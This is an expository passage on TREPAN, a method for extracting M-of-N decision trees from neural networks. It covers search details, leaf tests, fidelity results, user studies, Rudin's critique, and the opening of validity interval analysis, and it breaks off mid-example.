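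With many candidate conditions and a large sample, a search like this can nearly always find a change that raises the gain slightly. To keep tests from growing long for such small improvements, TREPAN accepts a change only if the new test divides the sample significantly differently from the old one, according to a chi-squared test. When the search ends, TREPAN goes through the conditions once, in the order it added them, and deletes any whose removal does not lower the gain, with M either unchanged or reduced by one.

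Craven measured the effect of these refinements on ID2-of-3+, his improved version of ID2-of-3, which uses the same search as TREPAN but learns from the true labels. Without the chi-squared test, the trees listed more conditions on all six problems. On NETtalk, which concerns stress in English words, the number rose from 258 to about 630. Accuracy fell significantly on NETtalk and Congressional voting. Leaving out the deletion step mattered only on NETtalk, where it added about 198 conditions. He did not repeat these experiments with TREPAN itself, whose larger samples should make it less prone to fitting noise.

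### The perceptron again

The perceptron from the background section outputs 1 exactly when x1 is true and at least two of the conditions "x2 true", "x3 true" and "x5 false" hold. Suppose all 32 inputs are equally likely. TREPAN would work from a random sample, but 32 inputs are few enough to list, so we can compute the gains exactly.

Eight of the 32 inputs have output 1, so the entropy at the root is 0.811 bits. When x1 is false, the output is always 0, and when x1 is true, the output is 1 in half of the cases. Splitting on x1 therefore reduces the average entropy to 0.5 · 0 + 0.5 · 1 = 0.5 bits, a gain of 0.311 bits. The splits on x2, x3 and x5 each gain 0.062 bits, and the split on x4 gains nothing, so x1 is the seed.

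A hill-climbing search would move to a new test only if a single change improved on the current one. Starting from x1, the best tests it could reach in one change are 2-of-{x1, x2}, 2-of-{x1, x3} and 2-of-{x1, "x5 false"}. Each gains 0.298, slightly less than x1 alone, so x1 would stay as the root test.

The branch where x1 is false is finished. The other branch holds 16 inputs, half with output 1, so its mixture is 1 bit. There the search goes as follows:

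| Test when x1 is true | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|
| x2 | 0.189 |
| 2-of-{x2, x3} | 0.311 |
| 2-of-{x2, x3, not x5} | 1.000 |

The last test separates the classes completely, and the tree agrees with the perceptron on every input. The tree has two internal nodes and contains four conditions. A tree limited to single-feature tests would need six internal nodes to represent the same function.

The example also shows that f(N) does not predict how much a split will improve fidelity. Before the split on x1, the single leaf predicts 0 and matches the network on 24 of the 32 inputs. After the split, the "x1 true" leaf holds eight inputs of each class, so the tree still matches the network on 24 inputs whichever class that leaf predicts. Fidelity stays at 75% until the second test raises it to 100%.

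### What a wider search finds

In his thesis, Craven replaced hill climbing with a beam search of width two, which keeps the two best tests found so far and tries to extend both. A test that is slightly worse than the best one can then survive long enough to lead somewhere better. At the perceptron's root, that makes a difference:

| Test at the root | Gain (bits) | Gain ratio |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.311 | 0.311 |
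| 2-of-{x1, x2} | 0.298 | 0.367 |
| 2-of-{x1, x2, x3} | 0.311 | 0.311 |
| 3-of-{x1, x2, x3} | 0.294 | 0.540 |
| 3-of-{x1, x2, x3, not x5} | 0.586 | 0.654 |

If the beam keeps 2-of-{x1, x2} in second place, its next step can be 2-of-{x1, x2, x3}, and one more change gives 3-of-{x1, x2, x3, not x5}. A tree with that test as its only internal node agrees with the network on 15 of every 16 inputs. The exceptions are the two inputs with x1 false, x2 and x3 true, and x5 false (x4 can be either). Three of the four conditions hold, so the tree predicts 1, but the network outputs 0 because x1 is false. They disagree because an M-of-N test counts every condition once, while this perceptron in effect counts x1 twice.

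The "true" branch of the root holds all the remaining disagreement. Its f is 5/16 · 1/5 = 1/16, and splitting it on x1 removes that disagreement. TREPAN allows this split because its ban on reusing a feature applies only between M-of-N tests. So both searches reach a perfect tree with two internal nodes. With only one internal node allowed, the wider search would give 94% fidelity and hill climbing 75%.

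Whether the search gets there depends on what the beam holds. Craven's pseudocode starts with only the seed in the beam, which leaves the second place open for a widened test, but his explanation has the beam holding both "x1 true" and "x1 false". Both have a gain of 0.311, so if they filled the beam, 2-of-{x1, x2} could not enter and the search would stop at x1.

That explanation is also mistaken. In Craven's example, the class depends on 2-of-{not x1, not x2, not x3} and x1 is the best single feature. He argues that a hill-climbing search starting from "x1 true" would miss this test, while a beam can keep both "x1 true" and "x1 false". But "at least two of the three are false" is the opposite of "at least two are true", so the test 2-of-{x1, x2, x3} splits the inputs in the same way, with the branches swapped. In general, an M-of-N test fails exactly when at least N − M + 1 of its conditions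 fail, so every test the search can reach from "x1 false" has an equivalent it can reach from "x1 true". A beam can help in cases like the perceptron's root, where every single change makes the test worse but two or three changes together make it better.

There is little evidence that the beam search helps in practice. On five of the six problems, ID2-of-3+ was slightly more accurate with the beam than with hill climbing, but none of the differences was statistically significant. On the telephone problem, hill climbing was significantly better, with 62.4% accuracy against 60.4%. The hill-climbing trees tended to have more nodes, with simpler tests.

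The table's last column shows the gain ratio, which Craven and Shavlik used in their paper. It divides the gain by the info of the split itself, which depends on the proportion of inputs going each way, regardless of class. C4.5 uses it to counter information gain's preference for tests with many outcomes. Craven dropped it in the thesis because TREPAN's tests always have two outcomes. The choice of measure still affects which test is chosen, because the ratio favours lopsided splits. On the perceptron, the ratio rises from 0.311 to 0.367 and 0.540 as the search adds x2 and x3, raising M each time, and then to 0.654 as it adds "x5 false" without raising M. With this measure, hill climbing reaches the 3-of-4 test at the root without a beam.

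### What M-of-N tests contributed

Craven compared TREPAN with a version that could use only single-feature tests, on the same six problems. On most of them, the M-of-N trees were more faithful than single-feature trees with the same number of nodes. The difference was largest for promoters, where an M-of-N tree with one internal node was more faithful than much larger single-feature trees. On the protein-coding and NETtalk problems, trees with a few M-of-N tests were about as faithful as much larger single-feature trees.

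Counting nodes makes trees with M-of-N tests look simpler than they are, as Craven acknowledges, because one node can list a dozen conditions. For the perceptron, M-of-N tests cut the number of nodes from six to two but the number of conditions only from six to four. The promoter result reflects more than the way size is counted, though. Craven found that the promoter networks gave significant weight to many of the 57 inputs. When a class depends on the combined weight of many small pieces of evidence, counting how many conditions hold is a natural way to describe it, while a tree of single-feature tests needs separate branches for the combinations.

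M-of-N tests may also make it safer to stop growing the tree early. C4.5 and CART grow trees that are too large and then cut them back, because a split that looks useless may lead to a good one below it. Suppose the class is 1 when exactly one of two yes/no features is true, with all four combinations equally likely. Neither feature alone has any gain, so a learner that tests single features and stops when there is no gain would make no split. The test 1-of-{x1, x2} gains 0.311 bits, because it isolates the case where both are false. Craven reports that TREPAN did not seem to suffer from stopping too early, and suggests M-of-N tests as one explanation.

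### When a node becomes a leaf

TREPAN makes a node a permanent leaf if the network very likely gives nearly all the inputs that reach it the same class. Let p be the true share of those inputs that belong to the node's most common class. TREPAN requires the probability that p is below 1 − ε to be less than α, where the user sets the tolerance ε and the significance level α.

The calculation uses a standard confidence interval for a proportion. If a share p̂ of n sampled inputs belongs to the class, then with confidence 1 − α,

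p ≥ [p̂ + z²/2n − z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. TREPAN applies the test only if the sample is unanimous, so p̂ = 1. The square root then equals z/2n, the last two terms of the numerator cancel, and the bound becomes

p ≥ 1 / (1 + z²/n) = n / (n + z²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to 1 − ε and solving for n gives the number of unanimous inputs required:

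n = z²(1 − ε)/ε

In the paper, Craven and Shavlik set both parameters to 0.05. Then z = 1.645, z² = 2.706, and n = 2.706 · 19 = 51.4, so 52 agreeing inputs are enough. The interval is an approximation, and an exact binomial calculation would give 59. If fewer inputs than n have reached the node, TREPAN draws more and queries the network until it has enough or finds one with a different class, in which case the node stays open.

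In the thesis, Craven lowered the significance level to 0.01. With ε still at 0.05, the formula then requires 103 inputs. But this version gives every new node a sample of at least 10,000 inputs before it applies the test. The number required is therefore already there, unless ε is far smaller than 0.05, and the test amounts to asking whether the whole sample has one class. The thesis version is much more reluctant to close a node than the paper's, which can close one after 52 queries. The extra strictness costs little, because a node with a handful of exceptions among 10,000 inputs has a very low f and waits at the back of the queue. (A unanimous sample, however large, does not prove that the region has no exceptions.)

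### Choosing the tree to return

When the network is complicated, few nodes in its tree pass the leaf test, so the limit on internal nodes usually determines the tree's size. Setting this limit lets the user control the tradeoff between fidelity and readability, which Craven found lacking in earlier methods.

TREPAN adds one internal node at a time, which produces a nested sequence of trees, and the largest is not always the best. In the thesis, Craven set aside 10% of the training examples as a validation set and returned the tree with the highest fidelity on it. Because these examples are real, they can expose a tree that has begun to follow the network on artificial inputs at the expense of real ones. Validation cannot change the tests a tree has already chosen, however, and it measures fidelity coarsely on small problems. The heart-disease data has 303 patients, and after a tenth of them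 go to testing, the validation set has about 27, so each patient accounts for nearly four percentage points of the fidelity score.

Last, TREPAN replaces each subtree whose leaves all predict the same class with a single leaf, working from the bottom of the tree up. The replacement doesn't affect the tree's predictions. Such subtrees arise because a test can have positive gain without changing any prediction. If the perceptron's root tested x2, for example, the output would be 1 for 3/8 of the inputs on one side and 1/8 on the other, so both leaves would predict 0.

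The two published versions of TREPAN differ in most of these details:

| | Craven and Shavlik, paper | Craven, thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Measure for choosing tests | Gain ratio | Information gain |
| Search for M-of-N tests | Hill climbing | Beam of width two |
| Significance test for each change | None described | Chi-squared, level 0.05 |
| Deletion of unneeded conditions | None described | One pass after the search |
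| Minimum sample per node | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Significance level of the leaf test | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Maximum internal nodes | 15 | 31 |
| Tree returned | The last one grown | The one with the highest validation fidelity |

A result reported for "TREPAN" therefore depends on which version produced it.

### How the work grows with the problem

Craven analyzed TREPAN's worst-case running time. At a node of depth d, drawing a sample of size m takes time of order d·m²·n·v + d·m·n²·v², where n is the number of features and v is the largest number of values that any discrete feature has.

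Finding an M-of-N test takes longer. A test may contain up to about n·v conditions, so evaluating it on m inputs takes about m·n·v steps. Each round of the search considers about m·n changes, because a numerical feature can have up to m thresholds, and there can be up to n·v rounds. Multiplying the three gives

m²·n³·v²

which exceeds the cost of drawing the sample as long as the depth is no greater than the number of features. With only single-feature tests, drawing the sample becomes the larger part of the work, and the total falls to order d·m²·n. The factor m² in the main formula comes from the thresholds. If all features are yes/no, the same reasoning gives m·n³.

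Doubling the number of features can therefore multiply the work at a node by eight. This growth is much slower than the exponential growth of a search through all candidate rules. The size of the network affects the work only by changing the time it takes to classify one input. Craven assumes this time is constant, and then checks the case of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares each new input with its whole training set. If that set is about as large as the sample, the extra work is of order m², which does not change the order of the total.

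These formulas give the work needed for one node, and the user's size limit caps the number of nodes, but neither determines how large a tree must be to reach a given fidelity. To address that question, Craven turned to PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. A PAC learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, produce a description that is wrong on at most a share ε of inputs. Its running time must grow at most polynomially with the size of the problem, 1/ε and 1/δ. If the network supplies the labels, an error is a disagreement with the network, so the error rate is one minus the fidelity.

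Craven found no theoretical result that covers TREPAN. The closest is from 1993, when Bshouty proved that a learner that can make membership queries, as TREPAN does, can efficiently learn any function of yes/no features that a decision tree can express. But his algorithm returns a circuit of ANDs and ORs instead of a tree, and its running time depends on the size of the smallest tree that matches the function exactly. For a neural network, that tree can be enormous even when a small one would be nearly as good.

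A variant called agnostic PAC learning requires only a description close to the best in a given class. This suits rule extraction, where the user wants the most faithful tree of a readable size. Auer and colleagues had an algorithm that does this for trees with d levels of tests, in time of order n^d · m^(d−1) · log m. This is practical for two levels, but with five levels and 50 features the factor n^d alone is about 300 million. Their two-level version was more accurate than C4.5 on only five of 15 problems, since two levels of single-feature tests cannot express much.

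*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) presents TREPAC, a descendant of TREPAN that queries a two-class model as an oracle and was designed with neural networks in mind. Like TREPAN, it keeps a queue of nodes to expand. At each node it picks the two-way split that leaves the lowest entropy, the same measure of mixture as info above. It uses the PAC framework to estimate how many examples to draw and how many internal nodes the tree needs, whereas Craven set both numbers by hand. TREPAC stops when the queue is empty, the tree reaches its size limit, or the tree's error on the sampled examples falls below a preset bound.

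## How well TREPAN's trees matched their networks, and whether people can read them

Craven and Shavlik first tested TREPAN on four problems: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters in DNA, recognising stretches of DNA that code for proteins, and predicting the party of members of the US House of Representatives from their votes. They removed one vote, on a freeze of physicians' fees, to make the last problem harder.

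Craven and Shavlik used ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and holds back each in turn for testing. They used four parts for the protein-coding data. Each network had one hidden layer or none. For comparison, they trained C4.5 and ID2-of-3 on the true labels. They measured accuracy and fidelity on the held-back cases, which are real, so agreement with the network on TREPAN's artificial inputs did not count towards fidelity.

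| Problem | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | ID2-of-3 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 90.9% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 83.5% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 74.6% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 87.8% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

On all four problems, TREPAN's trees were more accurate than those of both tree learners but less accurate than the networks. TREPAN's lead over both learners was statistically significant on every problem except promoters. Since TREPAN learns only from the network's outputs, the extra accuracy must have come from the network.

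Craven explains in his thesis that he chose his problems because networks did better on them than tree learners did. His results therefore can't show how often it is worth training a network and extracting a tree from it instead of growing a tree directly.

### Six problems in the thesis

For the thesis, Craven added two problems, stress in English words (NETtalk) and telephone line faults. He used the later version of TREPAN, with its larger samples and wider search, and compared it with C4.5 and ID2-of-3+, his improved version of ID2-of-3.

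| Problem | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | ID2-of-3+ accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.4% | 91.9% | 93.1% | 94.1% |
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 74.6% | 76.2% | 83.2% | 96.0% |
| NETtalk | 87.2% | 80.9% | 85.3% | 83.9% | 91.0% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 85.0% | 82.7% | 87.4% | 89.1% |
| Telephone faults | 65.3% | 60.7% | 60.4% | 63.3% | 89.3% |
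| Voting | 92.2% | 89.7% | 90.8% | 91.3% | 96.8% |

(The thesis gives the voting fidelity as 97.7% in its chapter summary.)

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than both alternatives on five problems, and the difference was significant on protein coding, heart disease and telephone faults. On NETtalk, ID2-of-3+ was significantly more accurate than TREPAN. Craven attributes this to the limit of 31 internal nodes on TREPAN's trees. TREPAN's NETtalk trees averaged 26 internal nodes, compared with 137 for ID2-of-3+, and TREPAN's fidelity on this problem kept rising as its trees grew.

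Craven gives fidelity only for TREPAN's trees in this comparison, so it is hard to know how much of the agreement came from querying the network. Two models that are both usually right will often agree. On the voting problem, C4.5's tree was 89.7% accurate and could have agreed with the network on anything from 81.9% to 97.5% of cases. TREPAN's tree agreed on 96.8%, which is within that range. Heart disease is the only problem where the accuracies alone are enough to show that TREPAN's tree matched the network more closely than C4.5's did. C4.5's tree was 9.9 points less accurate than the network there, so the two could have agreed on at most 90.1% of patients, while TREPAN's tree agreed on 96.0%.

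### Agreement on the network's mistakes

An overall fidelity score can hide a weakness on the cases an auditor cares about most, the ones the network gets wrong. For the four two-class problems, Craven's averages are enough to work out how the trees did on them. When a tree and a network disagree about a two-class case, exactly one of them is right. The share of all cases where the tree is right and the network wrong is therefore

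[(1 − fidelity) − (network accuracy − tree accuracy)] / 2

For protein coding, the network is wrong on 5.9% of cases. The tree is right where the network is wrong on (5.9 − 1.0)/2 = 2.45% of all cases, so it repeats only 3.45/5.9, or 58%, of the network's errors.

| Problem | Cases the network gets wrong | Share of those errors the tree repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Protein coding | 5.9% | 58% |
| Heart disease | 15.5% | 91% |
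| Promoters | 9.4% | 59% |
| Voting | 7.8% | 85% |

The heart-disease trees reproduced the network's mistakes almost as faithfully as its correct answers. On the two DNA problems, the trees reproduced about four in ten of the network's mistakes, so a biologist could not rely on them to explain those mistakes.

### How large the trees were

Craven measured a tree's size by its number of internal nodes and by the total number of conditions in its tests, counting an M-of-N test as N conditions. C4.5's tests have one condition each, so the two numbers are the same for its trees.

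| Problem | C4.5 nodes | ID2-of-3+ nodes / conditions | TREPAN nodes / conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein coding | 153.3 | 63.3 / 344.3 | 9.0 / 70.5 |
| Heart disease | 15.5 | 13.0 / 37.2 | 10.7 / 24.4 |
| NETtalk | 87.8 | 137.0 / 258.0 | 26.2 / 68.8 |
| Promoters | 7.0 | 13.2 / 41.3 | 11.7 / 105.5 |
| Telephone faults | 35.0 | 215.0 / 475.5 | 9.5 / 26.3 |
| Voting | 11.2 | 7.1 / 14.5 | 11.5 / 29.7 |

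(One table in the thesis gives ID2-of-3+ only 109.9 conditions on the telephone problem, which is impossible for a tree with 215 nodes. The 475.5 comes from a later table.)

Craven concludes that TREPAN's trees are generally as comprehensible as those of the ordinary learners. Judged by number of conditions, this is true of about half the problems. TREPAN's trees were smaller than C4.5's on protein coding, NETtalk and telephone faults, and larger on the other three, with 15 times as many conditions on promoters. The telephone result is the most impressive, since a tree with about 26 conditions agreed on 89% of cases with a group of networks that had nearly 11,000 weights and biases in total.

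The later version of TREPAN also gained some of its extra fidelity by using longer tests. Between the paper and the thesis, fidelity on promoters rose from 85.7% to 89.1%, while the average number of conditions rose from 23.8 to 105.5 and accuracy stayed about the same. On protein coding, fidelity rose by 1.7 points and the number of conditions nearly doubled. Several settings changed at once, so the cause could be the wider search, the larger samples or the higher size limit.

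### A network that predicted the dollar

Two other tests used networks that other researchers had built without planning to extract rules from them. The first network, built by Andreas Weigend and colleagues, predicted the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. It started with 69 inputs, including interest rates, stock indices and currency futures, and its training procedure removed connections until only 20 inputs still had any effect. One of its three outputs predicted the next day's return. Craven used TREPAN to describe only whether that output predicted a rise or a fall, and tested the resulting tree on the last 216 trading days in the data.

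The network was right on 133 of those days (61.6%), TREPAN's tree on 131 (60.6%), ID2-of-3+ on 128 (59.3%) and C4.5 on 114 (52.8%). C4.5 had the same accuracy as a naive rule that tomorrow's rate will move in the same direction as today's. None of the differences was significant at the 0.05 level. The network's leads over C4.5 and the naive rule came closest, at 0.07, and TREPAN's lead over C4.5 came in at 0.09.

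A later article on the same network, *Understanding Time-Series Networks*, states that the tree "equals the network" in accuracy and that trees learned directly from the data do not match it. The first claim is fair, as the tree and the network differ by only two days. But TREPAN beat ID2-of-3+ by only three days, which is weak evidence that it predicts better. The two methods' trees differ much more clearly in size. TREPAN's had five internal nodes and 14 conditions, while ID2-of-3+'s had 78 nodes and 303 conditions.

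Fidelity was lower than on the classification problems. The tree agreed with the network on about 80% of days, and nodes after the first barely raised that figure. On the roughly 43 days when they disagreed, the two were right about equally often, so their overall accuracy was similar.

Craven defends the tree with a trading simulation. A trader who followed the tree's predictions each day made nearly the same profits over time as one who followed the network's, while the best of the conventional trees earned about ten percentage points less in total. He attributes this to most of the network's predictions lying close to zero, where a tiny change flips "up" to "down". The tree misses many of these flips but captures the strong predictions, which presumably matter more for profit. This is plausible but rests on a single run of 216 days.

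### A network that ran elevators

For the second test, Robert Crites and Andrew Barto supplied a network that controlled elevator cars in a simulated ten-storey building with four cars. It learned by reinforcement, from penalties for passengers' waiting times instead of correct answers, and it did better than the best hand-written control rules. For each state of the building, it estimated the long-run value of stopping at the next floor and of continuing past it, and chose the action with the higher estimate.

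Craven ran the network for 30 simulated hours with only downward traffic and gave TREPAN 16,623 states from the run as training data, each with the action the network chose. The tree agreed with the network on 89.4% of new states with only downward traffic, on 90.8% when some passengers were also going up, and on 91.9% when there was twice as much upward traffic. Reassuringly, fidelity held up on kinds of traffic absent from the training data.

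The tree was small, with four internal nodes and 14 conditions. Four of its five leaves make the car continue and one makes it stop. Craven does not report how often the network's output was "continue". If it was "continue" in most states, a single leaf that always predicts "continue" would also have scored well.

Craven plotted the network's estimates for the two actions in a sample of states and found that the tree's disagreements with the network clustered where the estimates were almost equal. Where one estimate was clearly higher, the tree nearly always chose the same action as the network. These errors make little difference to passengers, because the network estimated that either action would do about as well. Craven suggested giving TREPAN a third class, "either", to mark the states where the two estimates are close.

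### What a small tree can look like

Craven uses size as a stand-in for comprehensibility. He argues that, other things being equal, simpler descriptions are better, and cites psychological studies in which people preferred simple concepts. The trees printed in his thesis show that a node count can leave out much of what affects comprehensibility.

His example tree for protein coding has only two internal nodes. Each condition is that a particular codon, a three-letter word of DNA, is present or absent. The tree classifies a sequence as coding if at least 11 of 13 conditions hold and fewer than 14 of another 28 hold. Anyone applying it by hand has to check up to 41 conditions and keep two tallies. Writing out the 14-of-28 test alone as ordinary conjunctive rules would take 40,116,600 rules.

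Counting conditions equally can also conflict with expert knowledge. Three of the 13 conditions in the first test are the absence of the codons TAA, TAG and TGA. These stop codons mark the end of a protein, so a biologist would take any one of them inside a sequence as strong evidence against coding. The test allows two conditions to fail, so a sequence containing two different stop codons can still pass. The tree alone doesn't show whether the network also treats stop codons like any other condition or whether the M-of-N test has lost a distinction that the network makes.

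The example tree for heart disease is much easier to follow. It classifies a patient as healthy if at least four of ten conditions hold, such as being female, having no chest pain caused by exercise, or having a normal exercise test. Otherwise, it classifies the patient as having heart disease if the exercise test is abnormal or if any major vessel shows up on fluoroscopy, a kind of X-ray imaging. Four more tests classify the remaining patients.

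Even this tree is easy to misread. Two of the ten conditions name different types of chest pain and two name different slopes on an electrocardiogram, so at most eight can hold at once. One condition that counts towards health is a fasting blood sugar above 120 mg/dl, which doctors usually regard as a warning sign. The first test in the exchange-rate tree is a 5-of-10 test that contains both "below 0.39" and "below 0.16" for what appears to be the same measure, so a value of 0.1 would count twice. Craven's description of TREPAN rules out such pairs.

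### What happened when people used the trees

Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2019), in *TREPAN Reloaded*, point out that the complexity of a tree on paper does not necessarily capture how easily people can use it. They modified TREPAN to prefer features that people are likely to find familiar. Their method takes an ontology, a formal description of the concepts in a field and how they relate, and favours features linked to general concepts over specific ones. If s is the number of concepts that fall under the feature's concept, counting itself, and t is the total number of concepts, then

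adjusted gain = gain · log(s)/log(t)

In the lending example, the ontology yields 13 concepts. "Loan applicant" covers 2 of them, so a test on it keeps 27% of its information gain. "Entity" covers 12 of them, so a test on it keeps 97% of its gain. A feature missing from the ontology gets a gain of zero, so the tree can never test it.

Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021) report the full user study in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*. They trained one network on heart disease and another on loan applications, then used both versions of TREPAN to extract small, medium and large trees from each network, 12 in all. Each of the 63 participants worked with the trees for one subject. In the classification task, they used a tree to classify a described case. In the inspection task, they judged whether a statement such as "your level of education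 affects your eligibility for a loan" was true of the tree. In the "empowerment" task, they had to find an action that would change an unfavourable decision.

| Task | Correct with TREPAN | Correct with TREPAN Reloaded | Mean time, TREPAN | Mean time, TREPAN Reloaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 87% | 94% | 43 s | 24 s |
| Inspection | 78% | 90% | 28 s | 21 s |
| Empowerment | 49% | 67% | 117 s | 58 s |

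The results partly support Craven's use of size. Participants made more mistakes on more complex trees, took longer over them and rated them harder to understand. But people read the ontology-based trees more accurately even when the analysis held complexity constant, so which features a tree mentions matters as well as how many. In the empowerment task, which asked what a rejected applicant or a patient could do differently, participants using ordinary TREPAN trees answered correctly only about half of the time.

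The study has several limitations. Confalonieri and colleagues recruited students, friends and acquaintances, and 28 of the 63 participants had a doctorate. Each combination of subject, size and method had only one tree, so part of the difference could come from those particular trees. The study also didn't test Craven's claim that TREPAN's trees are as readable as C4.5's, because participants never worked with a tree that C4.5 had learned from the data.

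The study also provides no evidence about M-of-N tests. Its complexity measure is

U = α·n/5 + (1 − α)·b/25

where n is the number of leaves, b is the number of branches on the paths to them, and α sets the balance between the two. Conditions inside a test do not count. Craven's protein-coding tree, with three leaves and 41 conditions, would score at most 0.6 for any value of α. TREPAN's trees in the study averaged 3.56 on heart disease and 2.89 on loans. By this measure, the protein-coding tree would be by far the simplest of them, and few people would agree after trying to use it.

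Another experiment that Confalonieri and colleagues describe also counts against judging readability by size alone. Its participants, who had backgrounds in machine learning and programming, answered questions at least as accurately with extracted trees as with rule lists, even though the trees were much larger. They had trouble with the structure of rule lists, which are chains of "if, else if" statements, because each rule applies only if none of the earlier ones do.

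### A readable tree can still mislead

A participant in such a study can understand a tree perfectly and still be wrong about the network, because an answer counts as correct if it follows from the tree. In TREPAN Reloaded, the ontology for loans had no concept for credit history or education, so the trees could not test either feature. Someone who concluded from such a tree that education makes no difference to a loan would be marked correct, even if the network relied on education.

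In one of the small loan trees, the ontology also made gender the first feature tested, because gender is a more general concept than being married or self-employed. A TREPAN tree normally starts with the feature that best separates the network's classes, so an auditor who read the new tree the same way could overestimate the influence of gender on the network's decisions.

Confalonieri and colleagues argue that the gain in understanding outweighs the small loss of fidelity. Fidelity fell from 92.75% to 92.64% on the loan data and from 89.25% to 88.17% on heart disease. The heart disease figures match a test set of 93 patients, which would make the loss a single patient. So the two kinds of tree matched the network's predictions about equally well but used different features. A fidelity score can't show which tree is closer to the network's own reasons.

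### Descendants of TREPAN

Several later methods also query the network but build a different kind of tree. Olcay Boz objected that M-of-N trees suit only problems with an M-of-N structure and can become very complex on others, so his DecText (2002) extracts ordinary trees like C4.5's. ExTree (2004) also produces a decision tree and makes no assumptions about the network's architecture or training. Its trees were more accurate than C4.5's on most of the benchmarks its developers tried.

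X-TREPAN, from 2015, extends TREPAN to regression problems, where the output is a number. Craven had listed TREPAN's inability to handle such problems as one of its main limitations, and it forced him to reduce the exchange-rate network's output to "up" and "down". ConceptTree, described by Confalonieri and colleagues, groups related features under concepts that come from experts or from correlations in the data. On a large set of US economic statistics, it preserved TREPAN's accuracy and fidelity, but its developers did not test whether people understood its trees better.

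All of these methods need inputs that mean something to a reader, such as blood pressure or a vote in Congress. A short tree over single pixels would be as hard to interpret as the network. Confalonieri and colleagues suggest linking the features that an image network learns in its hidden layers to named concepts and building the tree from those, but this would mean looking inside the network, which TREPAN was designed to avoid. They also warn that such trees work less well as the number of features grows, because a readable tree can mention only a few of them. Their networks, like Craven's, had a single hidden layer and worked on tables of named features, so their results are weak evidence of how TREPAN would do on the much larger networks in use today.

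### Should anyone explain a network this way?

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use models they can read instead. An explanation that matched a model everywhere would make the original model unnecessary. Any other explanation misdescribes the model somewhere. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a user may not know which cases those are.

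Rudin adds that two models can make the same predictions for different reasons. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replied that the scores might depend on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, without using race itself. Readers of the loan tree with gender at its root could similarly conclude, wrongly, that the model it approximates must use gender.

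A readable model is not always as accurate as a network. In Craven's six problems, C4.5 was between 2.5 and 9.9 points less accurate than the networks. These figures do not refute Rudin's position that a carefully built simple model can usually match a complicated one when the inputs are meaningful features, because they come from tree learners of the 1990s on problems Craven chose because networks did better. His thesis also contains a method of the sort Rudin recommends, which learns perceptrons with few connections directly from the data and was competitive with the best of the other methods he tried.

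TREPAN's trees can also be used as readable models in place of the networks. On heart disease, its trees were 8.6 points more accurate than C4.5's and only 1.3 points less accurate than the network. A hospital could discard the network and make its predictions with the tree. Rudin's objection would then not apply, because the tree would no longer be an explanation of another model.

If the network stays in use, the harm done by a tree's disagreements with it depends on where they occur. For the elevator controller, they occurred mostly where the choice hardly mattered. On the DNA problems, the trees failed to reproduce about four in ten of the network's mistakes, which is a serious fault if people use the trees to find those mistakes.

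The best argument for an extracted tree is that its owner can check it against the network. Running both on a single patient and comparing their answers takes almost no work. A doctor puzzled by the tree's condition on blood sugar could take real patients, change only that value, and see whether the network's answer changes. ProPublica could not do this with COMPAS because the program was proprietary. Such checks can expose a false rule, but they cover only the inputs that someone tries. To confirm that a rule holds for every patient it describes, the doctor would need a method that analyses the network's weights.

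## How validity interval analysis checks a rule

To confirm that a rule holds for every patient it covers, a method has to reason about all of them at once. Thrun's method does this with ranges of activation. Stephen Gallant, of Northeastern University, had already used ranges in a simpler test, but it rejects some true rules. Most of what Thrun added addresses this problem.

### Gallant's forward test

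Gallant built expert systems out of small networks. During a consultation, his program had to decide whether the user's answers so far already determined the diagnosis. *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy* (Gallant, 1987) works through a case with three competing goals and three yes/no inputs, coded +1 for true and −1 for false. The goal with the highest weighted sum wins. The user has said only that V2 is true.

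| Goal | Bias | Weight of V1 | Weight of V2 | Weight of V3 | Sum so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| G2 | −2 | 2 | −1 | −5 | −3 |
| G3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | −4 | 4 |

G3 leads G2 by 7. The two unknown inputs can change that lead by at most |2 − 3| + |−5 − (−4)| = 2, so the program can rule out G2 without asking another question. In effect, it has proved the rule "if V2 is true, the class is not G2".

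The calculation works because Gallant bounds the difference between the two sums. Taken separately, G2's sum can lie anywhere from −10 to 4 and G3's anywhere from −3 to 11. These ranges overlap, so they are not enough to rule out G2. But no single case produces both G2's maximum and G3's minimum, because G2 reaches 4 only if V1 is true and V3 is false, while G3 falls to −3 only if V1 is false and V3 is true.

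Gallant's 1993 test, as Craven describes it, handles networks with hidden units. Each input that the rule mentions gets its stated value, and every other input gets its whole range. For each unit in the next layer, the lowest possible net input is then

lowest net = bias + Σ (positive weight × lowest activation) + Σ (negative weight × highest activation)

and the highest possible net input follows in the same way, with "lowest" and "highest" swapped. The squashing function turns these two numbers into a range of activation, which goes on to the next layer. If the range that finally reaches the output lies entirely on one side of the decision threshold, the test accepts the rule.

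Every input that the rule covers stays inside these ranges at every layer, so the test never accepts a false rule. It does reject some true ones. From the hidden layer onwards it treats each hidden unit as free to take any value in its range, whatever the other hidden units are doing. A small network shows how much this can lose. It has three inputs x, y and z between 0 and 1, three hidden units without a squashing function, and an output that adds them up:

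h1 = 0.5 + (x − y)/2
h2 = 0.5 + (y − z)/2
h3 = 0.5 + (z − x)/2
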